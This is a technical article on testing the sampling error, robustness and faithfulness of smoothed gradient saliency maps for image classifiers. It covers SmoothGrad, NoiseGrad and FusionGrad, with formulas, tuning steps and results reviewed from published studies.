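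The paper is also known for showing that changing the random seed can change an explanation, but it showed this for LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest blur that destroys a prediction. Bansal and colleagues did not test seeds for SmoothGrad, whose maps must also vary with the seed, by an amount that can be predicted from the standard error.

They also found that averages over a dataset can hide this instability, so a method with a steady average score can still give an unreliable map for an individual image. Across the methods and settings they tested, the localization error of a single map from an ordinary network typically varied by about half its mean.

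### Why FusionGrad's 100 gradients are worth fewer

FusionGrad's 100 gradients are not 100 independent samples, because each noisy network produces ten of them. The original formula also reuses the same noisy inputs for every network, which adds another term to the sampling error.

The variance of one gradient has a part $V_W$ that depends only on the network, a part $V_\varepsilon$ that depends only on the noisy input, and a part $V_{W\varepsilon}$ that depends on the combination. With $M$ networks and $n$ inputs, the variance of the average is

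$$\frac{V_W}{M} + \frac{V_\varepsilon}{n} + \frac{V_{W\varepsilon}}{Mn}$$

Drawing fresh inputs for each network changes the middle term to $V_\varepsilon/(Mn)$. Suppose, for illustration, that each part makes up a third of the total:

| How the 100 gradients are drawn | Equivalent independent samples |
|---|---|
| 10 networks, the same 10 inputs for all | 14 |
| 10 networks, 10 fresh inputs for each | 25 |
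| 100 networks, one fresh input for each | 100 |

Using 100 networks is the most precise option but requires ten times as many rounds of weight noise.

### A short tuning procedure

Tune on a few dozen images other than the ones to be explained, and then keep the settings fixed.

1. Set the starting noise: 10% of the valid input range for SmoothGrad, a 5% relative accuracy drop for NoiseGrad, or half of each for FusionGrad.
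2. Check the predictions under noise. If most noisy copies of an image, or most noisy networks, no longer give it the class being explained, reduce the noise.
3. Compute each map twice with different random seeds, starting with 50 samples. Double the number until the two maps rank the pixels almost identically, for instance with a rank correlation of 0.95. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking the error against a run with a larger budget, which works as well.
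4. Repeat the maps at half and at twice the noise level, again with enough samples. Treat a region that stands out at only one level as a finding about that level, not about the prediction in general.

Anyone who publishes a map should give enough detail for others to recompute it:

- the class explained, and whether the output was a raw score or a probability
- each noise level as an absolute number, with the range behind any percentage
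- the number of networks and of noisy inputs, and whether the networks shared inputs
- whether the program clipped noisy values, and whether it took absolute values or squares before averaging
- the random seed, and how closely two runs with different seeds agreed

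## How to test whether a map is robust

A robustness test alters the input slightly, recomputes the map and measures how much the map changes. The common scores differ mainly in how they summarise these changes in the map.

### Three scores

Let $M(x)$ be the map for a fixed class, and let $\|\cdot\|$ be the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, is the largest change in the map for any nudge $\delta$ within a radius $r$:

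$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|$$

Average sensitivity is the mean change over $m$ sampled nudges:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|M(x+\delta_j)-M(x)\|$$

The local Lipschitz estimate comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It divides each change by the size of the nudge that caused it:

$$\max_{0<\|\delta\|\le r}\;\frac{\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

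Lower is better for all three. The maximum is useful where one bad explanation matters, because the average can be acceptable even when a single deviation is large, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) points out.

Nobody can try every nudge, so researchers usually estimate the scores by sampling:

1. Compute the map at $x$.
2. Make $m$ altered inputs by adding to every feature its own random value between $-r$ and $r$.
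3. Compute the map of the same class at each altered input.
4. Measure the distance of each new map from the first, and take the largest distance, the mean distance or the largest ratio.

Yeh and colleagues used 50 nudges with $r = 0.1$ and averaged over 50 images. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) sampled real training points instead of artificial noise. A sampled maximum never exceeds the true maximum and tends to rise with the number of nudges, $m$, so scores are comparable only if they use the same $m$.

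Yeh and colleagues preferred max-sensitivity to the Lipschitz estimate because the Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit for the gradient of a ReLU network. If an input lies just beside a corner, an arbitrarily small nudge can change the gradient by a fixed amount, which makes the ratio of gradient change to input change arbitrarily large.

With random nudges on large images, however, the two scores contain almost the same information. A colour image $w$ pixels wide and high has $3w^2$ features, and a uniform value between $-r$ and $r$ has a mean square of $r^2/3$. The length of the nudge is therefore almost exactly $rw$, or 22.4 for $r = 0.1$ and $w = 224$. The results of Myana and colleagues fit this. On a ResNet101, SmoothGrad's max-sensitivity was 0.1391 and its Lipschitz estimate 0.0062, a ratio of 22.4. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) reports that an earlier attempt to establish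 which measure is better had no clear result, and the similarity of the two scores may be one reason.

### Why averaging steadies a map

Yeh and colleagues proved that a smoothed map is at most as sensitive as the original map is on average over the neighbourhood. With $\tilde{M}(x) = \mathbb{E}[M(x+\varepsilon)]$ as the smoothed map, their theorem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|\tilde{M}(x+\delta)-\tilde{M}(x)\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\!\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\|M(x+\varepsilon+\delta)-M(x+\varepsilon)\|\right]$$

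To prove the inequality, note that moving $x$ by $\delta$ moves every noisy copy by $\delta$, so the change in the average map is the average of the changes at the copies. Those changes partly cancel if they point in different directions, so the length of their average is at most the average of their lengths. The left side uses the same $\delta$ for all the copies, while the right side uses the worst $\delta$ for each copy, which cannot make the right side smaller.

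The theorem does not promise that smoothing helps at every input. Take the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ again, with input noise of 0.2 and a test radius of 0.1:

| Input $x$ | Max-sensitivity, plain slope | Max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad | The theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

At 1.05 the corner lies within the radius, and smoothing replaces a jump of 1 in the slope with a gradual change. At 1.2 the corner is outside the radius, so the plain slope is constant, but SmoothGrad's value still changes because its noisy copies fall on both sides of the corner. Smoothing therefore makes the map much less sensitive at the worst inputs and slightly more sensitive at some inputs where the plain slope is constant nearby.

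For NoiseGrad, the same argument shows only that the average map is no more sensitive than the noisy networks' maps are on average. It doesn't compare the average map with the original network's map, which could be less sensitive than the noisy networks' maps.

Yeh and colleagues tested SmoothGrad with 200 noisy copies per map. They rescaled every map to length 1, so that a distance of 0 means identical maps and about 1.41 means unrelated ones:

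| Maps | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, multiplied by the input | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied by the input | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by the input | 1.16 | 0.59 |

The paper describes SmoothGrad as improving sensitivity on every dataset, but it did not improve sensitivity for gradients on CIFAR-10. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about maps before rescaling. Averaging shortens a map when derivatives cancel, and rescaling it to length 1 also enlarges any remaining changes.

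In the same paper, Yeh and colleagues warn that a map that is the same for every input would be perfectly robust but useless, and more smoothing moves a map in that direction. When they widened the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while a separate measure of faithfulness improved at first and then got worse. They also point out that if a model is itself sensitive, a good explanation of it has to be somewhat sensitive too.

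Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, distributes each change in the score over the pixels, and a temperature setting controls how evenly. At a very high temperature, every pixel gets the same share, so the map is constant. In their tests, the maps became steadier as the temperature rose, but above about 3 they became worse at locating objects and ranking pixels.

### Random nudges and deliberate ones

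A map that survives random nudges can still fail under a nudge chosen to do the most damage, because an image can change in so many directions. A random nudge of up to 0.1 per feature moves a 224 by 224 colour image by 22.4 in total, but typically by only about 0.06 along any particular direction, so fifty random nudges will almost certainly miss a rare harmful direction.

In 2026, Myana and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search for nudges that changed the map but kept the predicted class, within the same radius as their random test. For Integrated Gradients, the largest change they found was between 1.8 and 3.7 times the random result, depending on the network. SmoothGrad scored well on the random test, but they did not run the optimised search on it, so their results don't show whether it resists manipulation.

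Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the false map should look like. They altered a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its map resembled the map for a cat, and made another map display a written message. They tested six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 ImageNet photographs each. The predicted class never changed, so a user who checked only the prediction would see nothing wrong. The network's outputs typically changed by around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

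They explain this geometrically. The images that receive exactly the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that a gradient rescaled to length 1 changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network the surface has sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite.

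This suggests rounding off the edges. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation with each ReLU replaced by a softplus, a smooth curve with a similar shape:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the softplus corner rounder and lowers the upper limit on the curvature. For a network with one layer, replacing ReLU with softplus has exactly the same effect as SmoothGrad with noise that closely resembles a normal distribution. In the one-unit example, $\beta = 8.7$ corresponds to noise of about 0.2. At $x = 1.05$ the softplus slope is 0.61, compared with 0.60 for SmoothGrad. The equivalence has been proved only for one layer, but the two kinds of map also looked similar for deeper networks.

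SmoothGrad and softplus both recovered the original explanation from a manipulated image as the researchers increased the smoothing. This alone is weak evidence of robustness, because the manipulation targeted the unsmoothed map. When the researchers targeted the smoothed maps directly, both methods' maps were still substantially more robust than unsmoothed ones, and about equally so. But softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 of each.

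Smoothing is less useful if the network already resists manipulation. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) tested maps averaged over uniform noise on CIFAR-10. Under attack, an ordinary network's smoothed maps preserved their pixel ranking better than its unsmoothed maps. For networks trained to have robust explanations, smoothing made little difference and did not always help.

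Training a network to resist attacks on its predictions may not protect its explanations. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, trained a network this way on MNIST, then attacked its maps. They measured what percentage of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there after the attack, where chance would give 25%. The overlap was 58.5%, barely above the 57.3% for an ordinary network. Training aimed at the explanations themselves raised it above 80%.

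Robust training looks much better when the nudges are random. Bansal and colleagues found that adding random noise to photographs changed the gradient maps of robustly trained ImageNet classifiers much less than those of ordinarily trained ones. For gradients multiplied by the input, Yeh and colleagues report that robust training reduced max-sensitivity on MNIST from 2.32 to 0.21. Part of that drop may only reflect smaller gradients in the robustly trained network. The researchers evidently did not rescale the maps to length 1, since two maps of that length can never be more than 2 apart.

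### Guarantees against every nudge

A failed attack is weak evidence that a map is robust, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no nudge up to a given length can change the map by more than a stated amount.

Levine and colleagues derived one for averaged maps whose values lie between 0 and 1. Their proof rests on a limit to how fast any average over normal noise can change. Suppose a pixel has an average value of $a$ and another has a lower value $b$. If the noise level is $\sigma$ and the nudge is no longer than $\rho$, the second pixel cannot overtake the first as long as

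$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge b$$

With $a = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.03$, the left side is 0.81, so no pixel at or below 0.81 can overtake the pixel at 0.9. Applying this to many pairs of pixels gives a lower bound on the number of top-ranked pixels that stay at the top.

The guarantee was useless for SmoothGrad itself. With the usual 50 copies, two pixels must differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 just to allow for sampling error. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which cut the required gap to about 0.06, but the result was still unsatisfactory. The likely cause is that they had to divide each noisy map by its largest value, so a few extreme pixels pushed all the others close to zero. Capping the top 1% of values gave much better guarantees.

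Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the highest-ranked pixels of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's final value is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top. This method gave useful guarantees on ImageNet, and a slightly relaxed version resisted actual attacks on CIFAR-10 significantly better than SmoothGrad. But it was no better than the squared variant of SmoothGrad, and its values are no longer the gradient of a blurred score.

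Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels instead of whole maps. They mark the top $K$% of pixels in each of 100 noisy maps and certify a pixel if it falls on the same side of that cut-off in more than 75% of them, with a statistical margin for sampling error. They compare 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. SmoothGrad is not one of the methods, but certifying the plain gradient this way is similar to Sparsified SmoothGrad.

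At the input level, almost none of the plain gradient's pixels were certified. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, did far better. This result counts against single gradient maps, but it does not show that averaged maps are unstable. A pixel that ranks in the top half in 60% of the noisy copies gets no certificate, yet its average over enough copies can be stable.

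Anani and colleagues also found that robust maps can be uninformative. When they computed the plain gradient at a ResNet-18's last spatial layer, nearly all of the pixels received certificates, but the maps had almost the same grid pattern for every image and located objects no better than chance. Even random noise can be certified if $K$ is small. At $K = 10$, a pixel with a random rank falls outside the top 10% in about 90% of the copies, which is enough to certify it as unimportant.

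The guaranteed distances are also small. Levine and colleagues used a total length of 0.03 for pixel values from 0 to 1, and Anani and colleagues mostly used 0.10. Rounding a 224 by 224 colour image to 256 brightness levels moves it by about 0.44. These certificates therefore don't cover even the rounding from saving an image in an ordinary file format, let alone the random changes of length 22.4 in the sampling tests.

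### How the scores can mislead

Drawing fresh noise for every altered input can add a lot of sampling error to a score. Suppose every pixel behaves like the ripple example, with a true average slope of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 2.12. Two maps of the same unchanged image, rescaled to length 1, would then differ by

| Noisy copies per map | Distance between two maps of the same image |
|---|---|
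| 10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

These distances are as large as many published scores. A tester can measure how robust the surrogate is by reusing the same random values for the original and the altered input, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared SmoothGrad maps of a ResNet-50. For NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, this means reusing the same noisy networks. Fresh noise is appropriate for measuring how much a user's map will change from one run to the next, but the tester should then also report the distance between two maps of the unaltered input.

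The scale of the maps can matter even more. ERIG gives each pixel a small share of the score, so its values are tiny. On the ResNet101, Myana and colleagues' raw max-sensitivity makes it about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients. By relative input stability, the advantage is a factor of 28. That score, which *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) introduced to make methods with different ranges comparable, divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input. Myana and colleagues compute it as

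$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\|\,/\,\|M(x)\|}{\|\delta\|\,/\,\|x\|}$$

The choice of score also changes how SmoothGrad compares with Integrated Gradients. By max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad was 5 to 17 times as stable on all six networks. By relative input stability, it was better on four and worse on two, including the ResNet101, where it scored 102 against 30 (lower is better). The comparison did not include the plain gradient, so we cannot tell how much of either result comes from the averaging. A ranking-based score, such as the overlap of the top pixels, avoids the problem of scale.

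The radius can also reverse a comparison. For the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ at $x = 1.2$, the plain slope is more robust than SmoothGrad at a radius of 0.1, with scores of 0 and 0.15. A radius of 0.3 includes the corner at $x = 1$, and the scores become 1 and 0.53, so SmoothGrad is more robust. Software defaults may not suit the images. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reset the perturbation bound in the Quantus library to 0.02, for images scaled from −1 to 1, to get a meaningful test of small changes. Reporting results for several radii is safest.

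With a larger radius, the network may also start to respond differently to the altered images. If the prediction changes, its explanation should change too, and a low sensitivity score would then be a fault. Testers can discard altered inputs whose predicted class or score has changed too much. *Rethinking Stability* also proposes dividing the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, which penalises a map most when it changes but the outputs do not.

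A map can have one kind of stability without the other. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal and Alam (2026) found that adversarial training made maps more stable when the input changed, but could also make them change when the prediction stayed the same and the scores barely moved. Adding a Gaussian filter to one of the network's inner layers during training improved both kinds of stability on three image datasets. Unlike SmoothGrad, this requires training a new network.

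Medical researchers have also tested whether maps stay the same when the network is retrained, which is different from robustness to input changes. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared the maps of two separately trained copies of Inception v3. SmoothGrad had the lowest structural similarity of all the methods, at 0.176 in one test and 0.270 in another. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, reached 0.643 and 0.836. Structural similarity favours coarse maps over fine ones, and two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different features. Even so, the low scores are a good reason for a clinician not to treat one network's SmoothGrad map as a finding about the disease.

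## How to test whether a map is faithful

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. Removal tests mask features, usually by blanking out pixels, and compare the model's response with the map. Agreement tests compare a smoothed map with the model's own gradient.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three accepted tests of faithfulness and finds that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The first test, infidelity, is explained below and measures how badly a map predicts changes in the score. The other two measure how far the score falls when only the most important features are kept, or when only those are removed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the general definition of faithfulness, not to measurement error. The definition leaves open which changes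 to try and how to combine the results, so testers have to justify their choices. For smoothed maps, the most important choice is the size of the change.

### Masking features

The simplest removal test is faithfulness correlation, which Bykov and colleagues used in their digit benchmark. With $x_{A\to b}$ for the input whose features in $A$ have the baseline value $b$, such as black, the tester draws many random sets $A$ of the same size and computes

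$$\mathrm{corr}_A\left(\sum_{i\in A} M_i(x),\;\; S_c(x)-S_c(x_{A\to b})\right)$$

A perfect map scores 1. Doubling every value in the map doesn't change the score, so SmoothGrad's shrinking of the gradients does not lower its score. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, scores rose with the size of the sets until a set could hold all the informative features, so scores are comparable only when the sets are the same size. The map should keep its signs, because blanking a pixel can raise the model's output as well as lower it. A gradient estimates the effect of blanking a pixel only after it is multiplied by the distance to the baseline, which puts sensitivity methods at a disadvantage in this test.

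Other removal tests blank out pixels in the order the map ranks them, first the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on such images. Hooker and colleagues blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects, and most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

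Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), was to replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour of the dataset, and to train five networks from scratch for each percentage. SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than SmoothGrad on this test.

A ranking is better if accuracy falls faster. Hooker and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the twelve uninformative features were gone.

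Besides requiring a lot of computation, ROAR has two other drawbacks. It tests new networks instead of the one that produced the maps. Also, if two features carry the same information, removing one has no effect, even if the original network relied on it.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a subtler problem: the shape of the blanked area can reveal the class. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good map leads the tester to blank out the object. A retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the blanked area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

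They describe this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the altered image and $B$ the mask that records which pixels are missing. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid B) + I(C;B) - I(C;B\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to infer from the altered image, but it is zero if the image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as with flat grey patches.

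Their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore hides the mask:

1. Remove the top-ranked pixels and fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise.
2. Run the original network on the filled images and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat with larger shares, and then again starting from the lowest-ranked pixels.

A good ranking of pixels makes accuracy fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. ROAD needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. When Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with its SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared versions, ROAD ranked the three methods the same way in both removal orders, while the earlier retraining tests ranked them differently depending on the order.

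### The case that smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues test directly whether a map predicts changes in the score. Subtract a change $\delta$ from the input. The true fall in the score is $\Delta_\delta(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x-\delta)$, and the map's prediction is $\delta^\top M(x)$, the sum over all features of the change times the map's value. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

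$$\mathrm{INFD}(M,x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\left(\delta^\top M(x) - \Delta_\delta(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Lower is better. The tester chooses the distribution of $\delta$. For plain MNIST maps, Yeh and colleagues replaced the whole digit with a noisy black image. For maps multiplied by the input, they removed random squares. They first rescaled each map by whatever factor gave it the lowest error, so the results depend on the relative values within a map. For comparison, the last column gives the score of a map that they computed specifically to minimise infidelity:

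| Maps | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Optimised map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| MNIST, multiplied by the input | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied by the input | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by the input | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Smoothing lowered infidelity in every row, by more than half for plain maps on MNIST but by only about 4% on ImageNet. SmoothGrad's infidelity was still much higher than that of the optimised maps.

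They also give a theorem about when smoothing helps. Let $z$ be a noisy copy of $x$ and $\tilde{M}$ the smoothed map. The theorem uses two constants, each the largest value of a ratio over all inputs:

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta,z}\left[(\Delta_\delta(z)-\Delta_\delta(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\delta,z}\left[(\delta^\top M(z)-\Delta_\delta(x))^2\right]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_z[\delta^\top M(z)-\Delta_\delta(x)]\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\delta,z}\left[(\delta^\top M(z)-\Delta_\delta(x))^2\right]}$$

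The denominator is the average squared error when the maps of the noisy copies predict the change at $x$. $C_1$ is small if the true change hardly differs between $x$ and its noisy copies, compared with those errors. $C_2$ is small if the errors of the copies have different signs and cancel in the average. The theorem is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\tilde{M},x) \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\;\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{INFD}(M,z)\right]$$

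The condition should be $C_1 < 1/4$, not the paper's $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, because the proof divides by $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$, which must be positive. At $C_1 = 0.5$ the denominator is $-0.41$, so the right side would be negative, but an average of squares cannot be. The bound guarantees that smoothing helps only if $C_2$ is also at most $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$. Using the triangle inequality in the same proof changes the denominator to $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which gives a slightly better bound that holds for any $C_1$ below 1.

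In practice, the condition holds when the gradient fluctuates a lot but the effect of the change $\delta$ is steady. This is more likely for large changes than for tiny ones, because the effect of a tiny change is almost proportional to the gradient and fluctuates with it.

The theorem also compares the smoothed map's infidelity with the average infidelity of the plain maps at the noisy copies, and the plain map at $x$ may have lower infidelity than that average. For example, lowering the input of the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ from 1.2 to 1.1 lowers its output by 0.1, exactly as the plain slope of 1 predicts. With noise of 0.2, the smoothed slope at 1.2 is 0.84, so SmoothGrad predicts a fall of only 0.084.

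In a small user study in the same paper, a large improvement in infidelity helped people identify what a network relied on, but the smaller improvement from smoothing did not. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks to tell birds from frogs. Each input had a picture in one half and a caption in the other, and one network relied on the picture, the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the network used. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than the plain gradient, at 0.38 against 0.55, but its users were right 50% of the time, the same as chance, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. With 32 answers per method, that is a difference of one answer. The map optimised for low infidelity had an infidelity of zero, and 88% of the guesses based on it were right.

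### What ROAR adds

The ROAR results seem to count against SmoothGrad, since removing its top-ranked pixels harmed the retrained networks less than removing random ones. The full results include a companion test, in which Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. Removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-ranked tenth of the image, and keeping the top 10% leaves the highest-ranked tenth. These are the accuracies of networks trained on each tenth for Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs, and Food101:

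| Ranking | Birdsnap, lowest tenth | Birdsnap, highest tenth | Food101, lowest tenth | Food101, highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 64.6% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 55.3% | 8.3% | 73.1% |

A good ranking should give low accuracy for the lowest tenth and high accuracy for the highest tenth. With whole photographs, the networks reached 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food101. Either end of SmoothGrad's ranking was almost as useful as the whole image.

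The most likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked SmoothGrad's values with their signs, which put the pixels with the most negative derivatives at the bottom. Those pixels influence the score strongly, while the unimportant ones, with values near zero, are in the middle. Squaring a single gradient map removes the signs, and it improved the map's result a little, from worse than random to slightly better than random. They don't report the effect of squaring the averaged map, which would settle the matter. Most people display the absolute values of a SmoothGrad map, and the ROAR result does not apply to a ranking by absolute value.

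Information in the mask may also have contributed. If the pattern of missing pixels reveals the class, accuracy rises for both tenths, as happened with SmoothGrad. Such a leak cannot explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared in the removal test, because it would have raised the accuracy there and made the method look worse.

The variants also rank differently on the two tests. SmoothGrad-Squared is far better at finding pixels whose removal leaves no useful information, while ordinary SmoothGrad is better at picking a tenth of the pixels that is enough for recognition. ROAR is therefore good evidence for ranking by magnitude, but weak evidence that averaging signed gradients makes them less faithful.

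### The case that smoothing costs faithfulness

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the fact that a smoothed map is the gradient of a surrogate. If $f$ is the original score and $\tilde{f}$ the surrogate, they define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde{f}) = \int \left\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde{f}(x)\right\|^2 dx$$

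Since many explanation methods do not specify their surrogate, they measure a stand-in based on the grain of the map. They split the map into spatial waves, from broad patches to differences between neighbouring pixels, and compute the share $P(\omega)$ of the map's power at each frequency $\omega$. The expected frequency is the average

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,P(\omega)\,d\omega$$

A grainy map has a high expected frequency. Frequency here is spatial, unlike in the ripple example. The stand-in for the gap is the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the plain gradient and that of the other map. These are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000 as in the paper:

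| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without shortcuts, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Smoothing lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the first network, 6% on the ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the transformer. The first network is a plain ReLU network without shortcut connections, the kind in which one would expect gradients to fluctuate most. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same kind of network with rounded ReLUs, the gap shrank to 0.005 because there was little fluctuation left to remove.

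Two maps can differ even when the gap in their expected frequency is small. Flipping a map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, but the flipped map highlights the wrong side of the image. The result for the transformer therefore shows only that SmoothGrad left the map's grain about as fine as before. With SmoothGrad, a tester can compare gradients directly instead of relying on expected frequency, because the map itself estimates the surrogate's gradient. The tester subtracts the map from the plain gradient and sums the squared differences, using enough noisy copies to keep the sampling error small.

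The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, since its surrogate is the model itself. Its gap would be zero even if it predicted nothing about how the model responds to a visible change. The gap therefore measures how much smoothing has altered the map, and it indicates a loss of faithfulness only if the plain gradient is the right baseline.

Smoothing can change a function's slope a lot while barely changing its score, as in the ripple example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(300x)$. With noise of 0.01, the average squared difference between the plain and smoothed slopes is 4.4, or 80% of the average squared slope, but the smoothed score stays within 0.01 of the original.

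Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that smoothing makes explanations of a non-robust model strictly more robust, and that SmoothGrad has a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness, so an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They support this with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network. The trade-off is compatible with the infidelity theorem, which guarantees an improvement only under certain conditions. It also fits the MNIST experiment, in which infidelity first fell and then rose as the noise increased.

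### The size of the change decides

Both cases can be tested on the ripple. At $x = 0$ the plain slope is 4 and the smoothed slope, with noise of 0.01, is 1.03. Multiplying each by the size of a step gives its prediction of how much the score will change:

| Step | True change | Plain slope predicts | Smoothed slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00396 | 0.00400 | 0.00103 |
| 0.006 | 0.0157 | 0.0240 | 0.0062 |
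| 0.01 | 0.0114 | 0.0400 | 0.0103 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.400 | 0.103 |

For a step of 0.001, the plain slope is off by 1%, while the smoothed slope predicts only about a quarter of the true change. For a step of 0.1, the smoothed slope is 15% too high, while the plain slope predicts more than four times the true change. The plain slope is more faithful for steps shorter than about 0.0063, which is 30% of the length of one ripple, and the smoothed slope is more faithful for longer steps.

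The infidelity theorem separates the two step sizes in the same way. For a step of 0.1, $C_1$ is about 0.006, and the theorem guarantees that the smoothed slope's infidelity is less than 1% of the plain slope's average infidelity. For a step of 0.001, $C_1$ is about 0.997, far above the limit of 1/4, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and smoothing makes the prediction worse.

With more than one feature, the step size can also change which feature seems to matter. Yeh and colleagues construct a score that rises with feature $a$ for a stretch, then with feature $b$, then with $a$ again. At $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$ the plain gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $b$ appears irrelevant. Raising $b$ by 0.1 doesn't change the score, but raising it by 4 increases the score by 2, as the heavily smoothed gradient of $(0.5, 0.5)$ predicts.

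When the tester adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, minimising infidelity gives the same least-squares slopes as C-LIME, the simplified version of LIME. The map with the lowest infidelity, $M^*$, is therefore SmoothGrad with noise level $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, $M^*$ becomes the plain gradient.

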